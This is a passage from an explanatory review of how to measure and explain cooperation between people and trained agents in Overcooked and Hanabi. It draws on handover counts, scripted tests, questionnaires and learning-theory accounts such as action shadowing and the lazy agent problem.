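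An evaluator could apply the calculation in Overcooked by copying the game at some moment, changing the person's last action and comparing the agent's action probabilities on the next timestep. This works directly only for the agent, because its policy supplies the probabilities. For the person, the evaluator would need a model that predicts human play, which would have all the weaknesses of the human proxies. Comparing single timesteps can also miss a response if the agent finishes another job before coming for the onion.

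### Recovering one player's movements from the other's

Convergent cross mapping, a technique from ecology, needs only a recording. If player X influences player Y, then Y's movements should contain traces of X's, and it should be possible to estimate where X was from what Y did. The method describes each moment by Y's recent positions:

$$\mathbf{y}_t=(y_t,\;y_{t-\tau},\;\dots,\;y_{t-(E-1)\tau})$$

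Here τ is the time between successive positions and *E* is the number of positions the method uses. The method finds other moments when Y had been moving in a similar way, averages X's positions at those moments to estimate X's position, and correlates the estimates with X's true positions. A correlation that rises as the method uses more of the recording is evidence that X influences Y.

In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) applied this to a chase in which three predators pursue faster prey. They compared three kinds of predator. "Chasers" headed straight for the prey and ignored each other. "Spring" predators also headed for the prey, but simulated springs tied their movements together. The third kind learned to hunt by reinforcement learning, using a method that gave them information about each other's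 actions during training.

Predators that follow the same prey will move in related ways even if they ignore each other. The researchers therefore made one predator swing like a double pendulum instead of chasing, and checked whether its movements still affected the others. The effect was strong on Spring predators, minimal on the learned predators and indistinguishable from zero on Chasers. The learned predators nevertheless had the highest mean reward, at 13.70, against 4.29 for Spring predators and 1.85 for Chasers.

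Barton and colleagues conclude that a high reward doesn't guarantee collaboration. The comparison supports this, but the test may underestimate how much the learned predators coordinate. The predators trained with teammates that chased the prey, so they may have learned to respond to that behaviour but not to a pendulum.

The Spring predators also show the drawback of defining collaboration as causal influence, as Barton and colleagues do. The springs pulled on the predators whether or not that helped them catch anything. A follow-up, *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018), proposes building the same definition into training.

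A kitchen also has shared causes, such as a soup finishing, which may send both cooks for a dish. Cross mapping would probably find some influence in the parallel game and more in the relay, but an evaluator would have to rule out the shared causes first. The person's whole route may also depend on where the idle agent stands, but the agent never moves, so cross mapping has no movements to recover.

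### Partners that follow a script

All the measures so far describe whatever happened in a game. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) instead set up situations where the right response is known in advance. They took the idea from unit testing in software engineering, where programmers write down an unusual input and the output it should produce.

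Each of their Overcooked tests starts from a chosen position with a partner that behaves in a set way. If the partner is blocking a dispenser, the agent should take the object it needs from a counter. If both cooks are holding the same object and the partner is closer to using it, the agent should put its own down. If the partner stands still, as someone might when called away from the keyboard, the agent should take over the partner's jobs. The score is the proportion of 50 runs in which the agent succeeds.

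None of the trained agents scored above 65%, and their test scores often conflicted with the average reward. For instance, test scores rose when the researchers started the training games from situations that had come up between human players. The average reward with 20 simulated partners stayed the same or fell, so the change would have seemed useless or harmful judging by reward alone.

Scripts also reduce noise. Knott and colleagues first tried games with real people, but behaviour varied so much that they would have needed huge samples to learn anything about robustness.

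An agent can pass some of the tests without the skill they are meant to measure. For example, an agent that always cooks alone will "take over" from a stationary partner without detecting that the partner has stopped. Knott and colleagues also tested a hand-designed planning agent with essentially no memory. It passed 75% of the tests meant to require remembering what the partner had done, more than any of the trained agents.

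The researchers discarded situations in which the right response was ambiguous, which is a more serious limit for measuring optional cooperation. For example, an agent that fetches its own onion while another lies on the counter hasn't clearly made a mistake. Blocking the dispenser removes the ambiguity, but it also leaves the agent little choice except to use the counter, much as in Forced Coordination. Leaving the dispenser free and putting the offered onion much closer to the agent would better test whether it is willing to cooperate.

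A scripted offer is most useful for testing the agent in the parallel game. The relay agent has already accepted 30 onions, and the idle agent would presumably ignore an offer, as it ignores everything else. But nobody offered the parallel agent anything, so we can't tell from its game whether it would have accepted.

### Which measures separate the three games?

The entries for collisions, influence and cross mapping are what one would expect from the games' descriptions. The other entries follow from the numbers given earlier.

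| Measure | Parallel | Relay | Idle agent | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 200 | 200 | 200 | Nothing |
| Gain over the better solo score | 100 | 100 | 0 | The idle agent |
| Agent's share of the steps | 50% | 67% | 0% | The idle agent |
| Agent's idle time | Near 0% | Near 0% | 100% | The idle agent, if it stands still |
| Concurrent activity | Near 100% | Near 100% | 0% | The idle agent, if it stands still |
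| Functional delay | None to measure | Short | None to measure | The relay, once the handovers are known |
| Collisions per soup | Perhaps 1 | Near 0 | Possibly 0 | Nothing reliably |
| Person's influence on the agent | Some | Strong | 0 | The idle agent; the relay only by degree |
| Cross mapping | Some signal | Stronger signal | No signal | The idle agent; the relay only by degree |
| Scripted offer of an onion | Unknown until tested | Accepts | Ignores | Agents that accept offers from those that don't |
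| Useful handovers | 0 | 30 | 0 | The relay |

No single measure reliably separates all three games. The agent's share of the steps differs across the three games here, but with a faster agent, the parallel game would have the same share as the relay. Influence may also put the games in the right order, but no obvious threshold separates dodging a partner from relying on one.

An evaluator needs only two measures, the agent's share of the steps and the number of useful handovers, and can calculate both from the same recording. If the agent's share is close to zero, the person did the work. Otherwise, the number of useful handovers shows whether each partner used what the other provided or they worked separately.

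If the partners worked separately, the next step is to run a scripted offer, since the agent may never have had an offer to accept. Solo games can come last because they take extra time with people, but they are worth running if the evaluator also wants to know whether the pair scored higher than the person would have alone. An agent could do half the steps and still add nothing to the score if it got in the way so much that the person made only half as many soups as they would have alone.

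## Do people want a partner that engages with them?

Evidence that two cooks worked separately doesn't show whether either of them minded. When one player can do the whole job, working separately may be the efficient choice, and some people may prefer a partner that makes its own soups and stays out of the way. Few handovers would then mean that the team was working as the person wanted, which is a serious objection to treating low interdependence as failure.

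A little arithmetic supports it. A person who puts an onion on the counter in Counter Circuit is taking a small gamble. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a pass saves the team six steps if the agent picks up the onion, and wastes four if the person has to come back for it. If the agent picks it up with probability *p*, passing pays on average only when

$$6p>4(1-p),\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>0.4$$

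In Biswas and colleagues' study, COLE used 30% of the items people put down in that kitchen, and FCP used 2%. People would be right to stop passing items and cook alone, but only because the agents were so unresponsive.

The objection is also weaker when an onion is already on the counter, because picking it up takes the agent little effort and the person has probably shown how they would like to play. Researchers can ask people whether they mind when an agent ignores them.

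### A lower score and better ratings

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues trained an agent that earned fewer points with people than another agent, E3T, but that people rated as the better partner.

Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), turns the usual recipe round. An FCP agent practises with many partners in one kitchen, whereas a CEC agent practises with a copy of itself in an enormous number of kitchens. If *S*(π₁, π₂, *m*) is the score that two policies earn together in kitchen *m*, the two methods maximise

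$$J_{\text{FCP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i\sim P}\big[S(\pi_i,\pi,m)\big]\qquad J_{\text{CEC}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m_i\sim M}\big[S(\pi,\pi,m_i)\big]$$

where *P* is the partner population and *M* is the set of kitchens.

Jha and colleagues use a toy game to explain why practising in new kitchens prepares an agent for new partners. In the game, two agents have to step onto different green squares. As in the lever game, agents that always practise in the same setting settle on a private convention, such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which may clash with a stranger's. If the squares and starting positions change every game, no such convention keeps working, so the agent has to respond to where the squares are and where the other player is going. On a grid they had never trained on, CEC agents from separate runs earned a normalised reward of 0.931 together, compared with 0.955 for a player that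 always responds perfectly.

The CEC agents' reward fell to 0.404 in a version with four ways to succeed instead of two. That was still higher than the reward from training with a partner population (0.251) or plain self-play (0.083), but the drop may matter for Counter Circuit, where two cooks can circle in either direction and pass things at several squares.

For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. It keeps the walls of one of the five original kitchens, removes everything else, and puts an onion pile, a dish pile, a pot and a serving hatch where at least one cook can reach them. Then it adds a second set wherever there is room, places the cooks at random and sometimes rotates the kitchen. The agents trained for 3 billion timesteps without seeing the exact original kitchens, but they saw the same walls many times with the equipment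 in other places, so the originals were not entirely new to them.

CEC agents from separate runs averaged about 131 points when paired with each other in the original kitchens. Agents trained in those kitchens with FCP, E3T or plain self-play scored less. The FCP and E3T agents had each trained in a single kitchen and, unsurprisingly, scored nothing in 100 newly generated ones. Jha and colleagues also trained copies of the CEC agent for another 100 million timesteps, each in one original kitchen. These fine-tuned copies scored higher than plain CEC in the original kitchens but lower in new ones.

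A good cross-play score could also mean that every run happened to learn the same habit, such as always walking clockwise, so the researchers paired agents from different training methods as well. CEC did about as well with these partners as the agents trained with a partner population.

They then recruited 80 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Forty played in Counter Circuit and forty in Coordination Ring. Each person played several rounds of 200 timesteps with different agents, in random order, and answered seven questions after every round. CEC and its fine-tuned version both scored higher with people than FCP did, but lower than E3T. But people found the CEC agents the most adaptive, consistent and enjoyable, and the least frustrating. CEC also collided with people least often.

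The fine-tuned agent's lead over E3T in the ratings was statistically significant (*p* < 0.01). The paper reports no such test for plain CEC's lead or for the difference in collisions. E3T had the advantage of training in the two kitchens. This might explain plain CEC's lower score, but it is a weaker explanation for the fine-tuned agent, which had practised there too.

### Adapting, or just making way?

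Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC scored lower because it was more adaptive, since an agent that goes along with a person's poor strategy may score lower than one that doesn't. They suspect that E3T may focus too much on the score. While playing with the agents, they noticed that CEC was much better at avoiding collisions and "getting out of the player's way", even where this might lose it points. They think collision avoidance is a general norm that CEC learned because it helps in many different kitchens.

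Adapting to someone's strategy is different from making way for them, though, and the difference would show in Counter Circuit. If a person starts passing onions, an agent that adapts will start cooking them, while one that only makes way will step aside and fetch its own from the dispenser. A person might well call both adaptive. The researchers didn't report handovers or how many onions the agents left on the counter, so it isn't clear which kind of agent people were praising.

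The collision result is also hard to interpret because the paper gives the average number of collisions, not the number per soup. E3T's teams delivered more soups, so teammates probably made more trips and had more chances to bump into each other.

Some evidence suggests that CEC agents are flexible about their roles. Jha and colleagues mapped where agents spent their time in Counter Circuit. Agents from plain self-play followed a fixed route and seemed to visit one pot at most, while a CEC agent moved around more evenly and was most often beside the pots, the onions, the dishes or the hatch. The researchers infer that a CEC agent may be better able to switch roles if a person forces it to. That is plausible, but an agent can visit every pot and still not cook a partner's onion. The generated kitchens may even have discouraged it from learning to, because a second onion pile and a second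 pot shorten the walk for a cook working alone and so reduce how much walking a handover saves.

The ratings of adaptiveness don't settle the question either. The seven answers had a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.87, a statistic that is close to 1 when people's answers to different questions rise and fall together. A high value is desirable when a questionnaire measures a single quality, but here it suggests that a high rating for adaptiveness may partly reflect how much the person liked the agent overall.

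Researchers could answer most of this from the recordings. If adaptation explains the lower scores, CEC should trail E3T mainly in games with people who played badly, and it should leave fewer of those people's onions unused. Until someone checks, making way seems the safer explanation, because the study's researchers saw it happen. The study still supports the objection at the start of this section, since people preferred the partner that was easier to share a kitchen with, even though the other earned them more points.

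### Hanabi, where nobody can work alone

Ratings had already failed to match scores in Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and try to build piles in the right order. They can help each other only by giving a limited number of hints about colour or number, and the team loses a life each time someone plays a wrong card.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play Hanabi with two agents without telling them which was which. One followed hand-written rules, and the other had learned to play with unfamiliar teammates. The researchers expected the learned agent to score higher and people to prefer it. Instead, they found no statistical difference in the scores, and people generally viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play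 well with others?*, players found it unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well.

The players seem to have wanted a partner whose moves made sense to them. The score can't explain their dislike, since it was about the same with both agents, and neither can being left to work alone, since Hanabi doesn't allow that.

McKee and colleagues studied people's impressions more directly in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022). They varied how much weight each agent gave to the other player's reward and how often it made a random move. People's ratings of an agent's warmth and competence helped predict whether they preferred it, even after accounting for their own score with it. People used more positive terms to describe agents that seemed warmer. However, the more competent of two agents tended to be less popular (odds ratio 0.81).

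One possible reason is that players in this game had separate scores, so a skilled partner could look like a rival. That reason doesn't apply to Overcooked, where the cooks share every point. But a very capable agent could still annoy a person by leaving them nothing useful to do.

Siu and colleagues later looked for properties of an agent that predict people's preferences, in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). They collected publicly available Hanabi agents, had every pair play together and calculated a set of measures for each agent. They then chose some of the agents to play with 241 people, including SmartBot, which follows common human conventions; several agents that had learned by reinforcement learning; and RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random.

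Some measures from games between agents predicted a person's preferences better than the score the person and an agent earned together did. These measures were how varied an agent's actions were, how well it teamed up with other agents, and whether it made dominated moves, such as throwing away a card the team could have played.

These measures give only one value per agent, so even 241 people can't make up for a small number of agents. But it makes sense that people thought less of agents that made dominated moves. Each player sees the other's cards, so these mistakes are easy to spot, much easier than an onion left on a counter.

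### Asking people about the partnership

Biswas and colleagues asked people to rate six statements, and Jha and colleagues asked seven questions of their own, so the answers are hard to compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) offers two standard questionnaires, each with a version for human partners. People answer both on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

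The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how people perceive their partner's conduct in a single interaction. Its 14 statements cover eight qualities that earlier researchers thought a good partner needs, such as being predictable, accepting direction and knowing its own limits. For example, people rate whether they felt the agent "made clear what it wanted to achieve". The Teaming Perception Scale measures the sense of being a team, which the researchers expect to grow over repeated interactions. It has three statements each about the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's contribution.

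The researchers tested the scales in three studies with 409 people. In the first, 94 students each played Hanabi with another person, with a rule-based agent, and with a learned agent that had practised only with the rule-based one. In the second, 182 people checked facts in encyclopaedia articles with four versions of a chatbot. One version helped, one also looked up sources, one also simplified the text without being asked, and one failed to help. In the third, 133 drivers rated the software that plans trips and charging stops for Tesla cars. They rated only its cooperativity, because the researchers didn't think the software had enough agency to be a teammate.

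The Hanabi averages show what the scales can pick up:

| What students rated, from 1 to 6 | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| The team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Their own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The learned agent came last by a wide margin, as Attig and colleagues had predicted, and the answers on the cooperativity scale were very consistent (an average alpha of 0.93). But this was an easy test of the scales, because an agent that has practised with a single partner usually plays badly with anyone else. The scales might not distinguish between two competent agents such as CEC and E3T.

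The small gap between the human and the rule-based agent is less certain. Before the students filled in the questionnaires, the researchers told them whether they had been playing with a person or an AI, and knowing this may explain some of the gap.

Students rated their own contribution almost the same whichever partner they played with. When they played with the learned agent, those who thought it less competent tended to rate themselves higher. These self-ratings therefore can't show who did the work, and Attig and colleagues advise particular caution with this part of the questionnaire.

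The cooperativity scale originally had a fifteenth statement, about whether the partner realised that the two of them had different approaches to the goal. The researchers dropped it because it fitted poorly with the others, and students were also less sure how to answer it. It may have been the most relevant statement for a kitchen where cooperation is optional, because an agent that keeps fetching onions while the person keeps passing them has not recognised that their approaches differ. If people can't judge this while playing, a questionnaire is the wrong way to measure it.

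Attig and colleagues haven't yet compared either scale with task performance, errors or how often people override the AI, and they leave this to future work. The gap matters because perceived cooperativity correlated strongly with perceived competence (0.74 on average), so people might rate a skilled agent as highly cooperative even if it worked entirely alone.

### When should ratings and handovers disagree?

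Ratings and handover counts should agree most closely when a person is trying to pass things to the agent and can see whether it takes them. If the agent leaves ten onions in a row on the counter, the person will probably notice and rate it lower.

They should disagree when the person never wanted to pass anything. If two cooks each make their own soups, there are no useful handovers, and the person may still be happy. They should also disagree when an agent ignores offers but is pleasant in other ways, such as by giving way in the corridor. Either situation could explain the favourable ratings from Biswas and colleagues' students.

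Disagreement in the opposite direction is likely where a task requires cooperation. In Forced Coordination, every soup takes four handovers, no matter how long the person waits for them. A person can therefore have a miserable game with many handovers, much as people disliked a Hanabi partner they scored well with. An agent can also engage more than a person wants, like the chatbot that simplified articles without being asked.

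People's ratings of a partner also depend on which other partners they have played with. Some of the agents in Jha and colleagues' study had trained in the wrong kitchen, and participants found those the most frustrating. In Biswas and colleagues' study, all four agents ignored most of the students' onions in Counter Circuit, so the students may not have known that a more responsive partner was possible.

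Researchers could separate these cases by asking people after each round whether they had been trying to pass things to their partner. Among those who had, ratings should be lower when more onions went unused. If they aren't, handovers matter less to those people than to the researchers who count them, at least in that kitchen.

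## Why would training on a shared score produce agents that ignore their partners?

In Counter Circuit, agents trained to raise the score mostly didn't take the onions that people put on the counter for them. Passing onions over the counter saves walking, so one would expect the agents to learn to do it and to take the onions people pass them.

Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is that cooking alone is safer to learn, because it earns points whatever the partner does. The other is that an unfamiliar partner leads the agents into situations that never came up in training, where they haven't learned useful behavior.

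Biswas and colleagues favour the idea that agents ignore their partners because cooking alone is safer. They write that agents rarely explore cooperative strategies during training and so often settle on uncooperative ones. But they take this explanation from earlier research on simpler games, and their own measurements don't show why the agents behaved as they did.

### When the best choice looks like the worst

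Claus and Boutilier studied the problem in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), using what they called a climbing game. Two players each choose *a*, *b* or *c* at the same time, and both receive the number in the matching cell of a payoff table.

| | Player 2 chooses *a* | Player 2 chooses *b* | Player 2 chooses *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses *a* | 11 | −30 | 0 |
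| Player 1 chooses *b* | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 1 chooses *c* | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both players would like to earn 11. At the start of training, though, neither has learned anything, so each meets a partner that chooses more or less at random. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give the average reward that Player 1 can then expect from each choice:

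$$Q_1(a)=\frac{11-30+0}{3}=-6.33\qquad Q_1(b)=\frac{-30+7+6}{3}=-5.67\qquad Q_1(c)=\frac{0+0+5}{3}=1.67$$

The choice that could earn 11 has the lowest average, and the one that can earn at most 5 has the highest. Player 2 also does best on average with *c*.

Claus and Boutilier's learners begin by both choosing *c*. While Player 2 keeps doing so, Player 1 discovers that *b* earns 6 and switches. Player 2 then discovers that *b* earns 7 and switches too. They stay there because a player who tries *a* alone loses 30 points. By then, *a* is worth choosing only if the other player will choose it at least 47% of the time. Learners also experiment less as training goes on, so they become less and less likely to try *a* together. Claus and Boutilier show that such learners will almost surely reach an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing alone, but that equilibrium may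 not be the best one.

Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of this game with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. Even with exploration settings chosen to suit the algorithm, the players ended on the best pair of choices in only 16% of trials. An optimistic version, which remembers the highest reward each action has ever brought, found the best pair every time. But when the researchers replaced the 7 with an even chance of 14 or 0, the optimistic version succeeded in only 7% of trials, because it ranked an action that had once brought 14 above one that reliably brought 11. A partner who once picked up an onion by chance could mislead an optimistic agent in a kitchen in the same way.

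In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura (2007) argue that agents ignore their partners because the reward depends on what both players do, but each learner credits it to its own action alone. This can make one action look better than another that could have led to a higher reward, a problem they call action shadowing. They expect it especially where failed attempts to coordinate bring a penalty. A closely related term, relative overgeneralisation, means preferring an action that does tolerably with many of the partner's actions over one that does very well with the right partner action.

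Matignon and colleagues define a shadowed equilibrium more narrowly, by comparing how badly things can go when one player departs from an arrangement and the other doesn't. An arrangement π̂ shadows an equilibrium π̄ if

$$\min_{i,\,\pi_i}U(\pi_i,\bar\pi_{-i})\;<\;\min_{j,\,\pi_j}U(\pi_j,\hat\pi_{-j})$$

where *U* is the expected reward, and π<sub>*i*</sub> is whatever player *i* does instead while everyone else (−*i*) carries on as before. In the climbing game, a single departure can turn 11 or 7 into −30. If both players are choosing *c*, a single departure never brings less than 0. The pair of *c*'s therefore shadows both of the better outcomes.

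Cooks in Overcooked can see each other, unlike the players in this game. Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that could see their partner's past choices, and these did not perform much better. They kept a separate estimate for every combination of choices, and learned that two *a*'s were worth 11. But when choosing, they weighted each combination by how often the partner had played its part, so *a* still looked bad if the partner rarely chose it.

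The size of the penalty for mismatched actions strongly affects whether players choose to work together. In another test by Matignon and colleagues, one player first chose between a safe reward of 7 and a situation where both players had to pick the same action to earn more. With no penalty for a mismatch, players using ordinary Q-learning ended up taking the joint option in all 200 trials. With a penalty of 100 points, they did so in only 6% of trials.

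### Passing an onion as a gamble

A failed pass in Overcooked costs a few steps, which is a much milder penalty. It can still be enough to put an agent off passing, as it can a person. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an agent decides before each game whether to pass onions or cook alone, and that the team then delivers this many soups:

| | Partner picks up the onions | Partner ignores them |
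|---|---|---|
| Agent passes onions | 5 | 1 |
| Agent cooks alone | 3 | 3 |

If a share *p* of partners pick up the onions, passing is better on average only when

$$5p+1(1-p)>3,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>0.5$$

If 30% of partners are like this, passing yields 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 soups on average. An agent that must treat every partner the same way should therefore cook alone, even though passing is the only way to deliver five.

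This fits Fulda and Ventura's definition of action shadowing, because cooking alone looks better on average but can never produce five soups. It doesn't quite fit their narrower definition of a shadowed equilibrium, because one player changing alone can at worst bring the team down to one soup, whether the pair starts from passing and picking up or from cooking separately.

In Forced Coordination, the bottom row would be all zeros, because the wall leaves the cook with the onions without a pot. Passing would then score at least as well as not passing, however rarely the partner picked anything up. That may be why agents that hardly pass anything in Counter Circuit pass readily in Forced Coordination.

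But an agent doesn't have to treat every partner the same way. It could put one onion on the counter, see what happens, and then pass to partners that pick it up and cook alone with the rest. It would deliver

$$0.3\times5+0.7\times3-c=3.6-c$$

soups on average, where *c* is the cost of the test. This beats cooking alone as long as the test costs less than 0.6 of a soup. One wasted onion should cost well under that, since fetching an onion is less than a third of the work of making a soup. So the shared score does favour an agent that adapts to its partner. The trouble is how training would get there.

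An agent that always cooks alone averages 3 soups. If, through random experimentation, it begins to pass in a share *q* of its games without looking at how the partner responds, its average falls to 3 − 0.8*q*, or 2.92 if it passes in a tenth of them. Training would therefore push the agent back towards cooking alone. Adding only the test doesn't help either. An agent that has learned to test but not to act on the result delivers 3 − *c*, and one that would act on the result but never tests delivers 3. The agent has to acquire both habits before it gains anything, much as both players in the climbing game have to switch to *a* together.

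Training can still produce cooks that pass to each other. In self-play, the partner is a copy of the agent, so *p* changes as the agent learns. If the copies start picking up onions more than half the time, passing will score better than cooking alone, and training will reinforce it. A small early difference could therefore decide whether a training run produces cooks that pass. This could partly explain why two COLE agents passed things to each other so much more than two HSP agents did.

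This explanation has a bigger gap. The calculation is about the cook who puts the onion down, but the main complaint about the agents is that they leave other people's onions on the counter. In the table, a partner that picks up onions does better than one that ignores them if the agent passes, and no worse if it doesn't. Waiting at the counter for more onions would be a risk, but taking one that is already there risks almost nothing. Avoiding a low average reward therefore can't be the whole reason for walking past it.

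If passing onions seems unlikely to raise the score early in training, this could indirectly lead agents to ignore their partners. The simulated partners will seldom pass, so an agent that practises with them will seldom find an onion waiting on the counter and will have little chance to learn that picking it up is worthwhile. A person who starts passing onions would then put the agent in a situation it has rarely seen.

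### What happens when training averages over partners

The two-stage methods try to prepare an agent for strangers by giving it many different partners. To the agent, though, a random partner is part of the kitchen, and what it experiences is a kind of average. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, write this as

$$P_{\mathcal D}(s'\mid s,a)=\mathbb E_{\pi^p\sim\mathcal D}\;\mathbb E_{a^p\sim\pi^p(\cdot\mid s)}\big[P(s'\mid s,a,a^p)\big]$$

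The term in brackets is the probability that the kitchen moves from state *s* to state *s*′ when the agent takes action *a* and the partner takes action *a*<sup>*p*</sup>. The formula averages this probability over the actions each partner might take and then over all the partners in the population 𝒟.

The average may not describe any actual partner. Suppose 30% of partners are willing and pick up an offered onion 80% of the time, while the other 70% pick one up only 10% of the time, by chance. Partners then pick up 31% of the onions overall, but no individual partner picks them up at that rate. A partner's response to a single onion is also quite informative. The chance that it will pick up the next one is about 64% if it picked up the first and 16% if it ignored it.

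An agent that remembers the first onion could use those figures, and would pass to one partner and cook alone with the other. An agent with no memory can respond only to the current state of the kitchen. If the kitchen looks the same after the partner has carried off the onion as it did before, the agent is back at 31%, and by the earlier calculation it should never pass. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a partner keeps the same policy throughout a game, but the agent can't infer it from a single timestep. Their agent therefore includes a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier timesteps. Other researchers have built agents that estimate the partner's strategy more explicitly.

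Memory may matter less than this suggests, because some of the evidence stays visible in the kitchen. An onion still on the counter shows that the partner hasn't taken it. An agent without memory could learn to pass only when the counter is empty, which would limit its losses with an unwilling partner to one onion at a time. This may be one reason a hand-designed agent with essentially no memory could pass most of the tests that Knott and colleagues had meant to require memory. Once a partner takes the onion, though, the evidence disappears, because a pot with one onion in it looks the same whoever put it there.

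Memory also isn't enough by itself. The agent still has to learn to test its partner, which lowers its score at first, and some training populations make that drop larger. A third of the partners in FCP's population are snapshots from the very start of training, when an agent acts more or less at random. They are meant to prepare the new agent for unskilled partners, but they would rarely carry a passed onion to a pot. Adding them lowers the share of partners with whom passing works, and makes an agent that averages over the population more likely to learn to cook alone.

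### Leaving the work to the partner

A shared score can also teach an agent to do very little. If a skilled partner delivers ten soups, the agent receives 200 points whether it helped or stood still. Its first attempts to help may even lower the score by getting in the partner's way. If they cut the total to nine soups, training will make standing still more likely, even though a competent helper might have raised the total to twelve.

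Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. Like action shadowing, it arises because the agent can't tell which part of the reward it earned. The underlying weakness, which Matignon and colleagues mention when discussing reward design, is that in fully cooperative games a player's own actions often affect its reward less than the other players' actions do.

A lazy agent and a solitary cook both ignore what the partner is doing for the team, but the solitary cook can score alone, while the lazy agent needs its partner to score. Training with partners of mixed ability should make laziness less rewarding, because an agent that stands still earns nothing when its partner can't cook. Laziness may still persist in games with people, who tend to make up for an idle partner.

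### Lost with a stranger

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues tried out the trained agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, using Cramped Room, the simplest of the five kitchens. When a human player did something slightly unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress, even though everything they needed for the next soup was still within reach. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly put an onion on a counter and picked it up again. This is much worse than merely preferring to cook alone, because an agent with that preference should keep delivering soups with any partner that stays out of its way.

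The researchers suspected that the agents had never been in such situations and had not learned how to continue from them. They used a small guessing game to show how this can look like a failure to coordinate. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Bob sees a light bulb come on and guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one. Each button controls two bulbs, an even-numbered one for a cat and the odd-numbered one next to it for a dog, so Bob can always identify the animal from the bulb, whichever button Alice presses.

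Unlike the lever game, this one doesn't require the players to agree on anything, but agents trained in self-play still failed with unfamiliar partners. If Alice always pressed the same button in training, Bob saw only two of the bulbs and never learned what the others meant. When the researchers trained a Bob with an Alice that pressed buttons at random, he got practice with all the bulbs and scored perfectly with every Alice they tried, without needing any skill in reading a partner's intentions.

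They then looked for the same effect in Overcooked. In each kitchen, they trained ten agents separately by ordinary self-play, and another ten whose practice games started from a wider range of situations. To collect those situations, they paused training at intervals, had every possible pair of the second ten play together, and saved every tenth state of those games. A saved state might have a half-filled pot, an onion on a counter and a cook standing in an inconvenient place. Each of the second ten then resumed practising with a copy of itself, starting each game from a random saved state. They repeated this process ten times, and both groups had the same total amount of practice.

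No agent trained with any of the others, so no two agents could develop a private habit by practising together. If they still did better with each other afterwards, it was probably because they had learned to continue from situations the others had been in.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with a copy / with others | Varied starts: with a copy / with others | Share of the gap closed (own arithmetic) |
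|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 | 58% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 | 87% |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 | 40% |

In the other two kitchens, the agents already scored almost the same with unfamiliar partners as with their own copies. In Counter Circuit, some pairs from the first ten delivered almost nothing, but with varied starts no pair failed completely.

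The change is large for such a simple intervention, and Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap is due largely to situations the agents hadn't practised. That explanation is convincing for Forced Coordination but less so for Coordination Ring, where 71 points of the original 118-point gap remain, or for Counter Circuit, where the agents still lose 44 points when they play with each other. Part of the remaining gap may reflect real disagreement, such as over which way round to walk. Some of the improvement also seems to come from ordinary skill, since the agents scored higher with their own copies too.

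The experiment was also limited because the saved states came from games between the same ten agents that later served as each other's unfamiliar partners. The agents therefore practised on the kinds of situations their test partners would create, and a person might create different ones. Starting all ten from one shared collection of states could also have led them towards similar routines, even though they never trained together. Pairing them with agents from outside the group would have been a harder test.

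The Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit rows matter most for whether agents ignore their partners, but they support different conclusions. In Forced Coordination, a score of 193 is between nine and ten soups, and each soup takes four handovers, so practice with unfamiliar situations must have led to many more handovers between strangers. In Counter Circuit, the score could have risen from 59 to 140 entirely because the cooks stopped getting stuck and each made their own soups. The paper doesn't count handovers, so it can't show whether the agents there began to use what their partners put down.

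### Is Overcooked the wrong test?

Gessler and colleagues use these results in their case against the original kitchens. They also argue that both cooks can see everything, so neither has anything to tell the other. Each can in principle work out a good joint plan from the current state, and most of the kitchens have only a few good plans. A method may do well there only because it gave its agents broader practice, like the Bob who had seen every bulb.

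Their replacement removes some of that information. A cook sees only the squares within a set distance, starting positions can vary, and the required dish changes at random between several recipes. A sign shows the current recipe, but in the new kitchens only one cook can see it.

In one pair of kitchens, the cook who can see the sign can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook for a while, with a small points penalty. In another pair there is no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct, so they could settle on a signal as they play. In the last pair there is neither a button nor feedback on deliveries, and the cook who doesn't know the recipe has to infer it from what the other puts in the pot.

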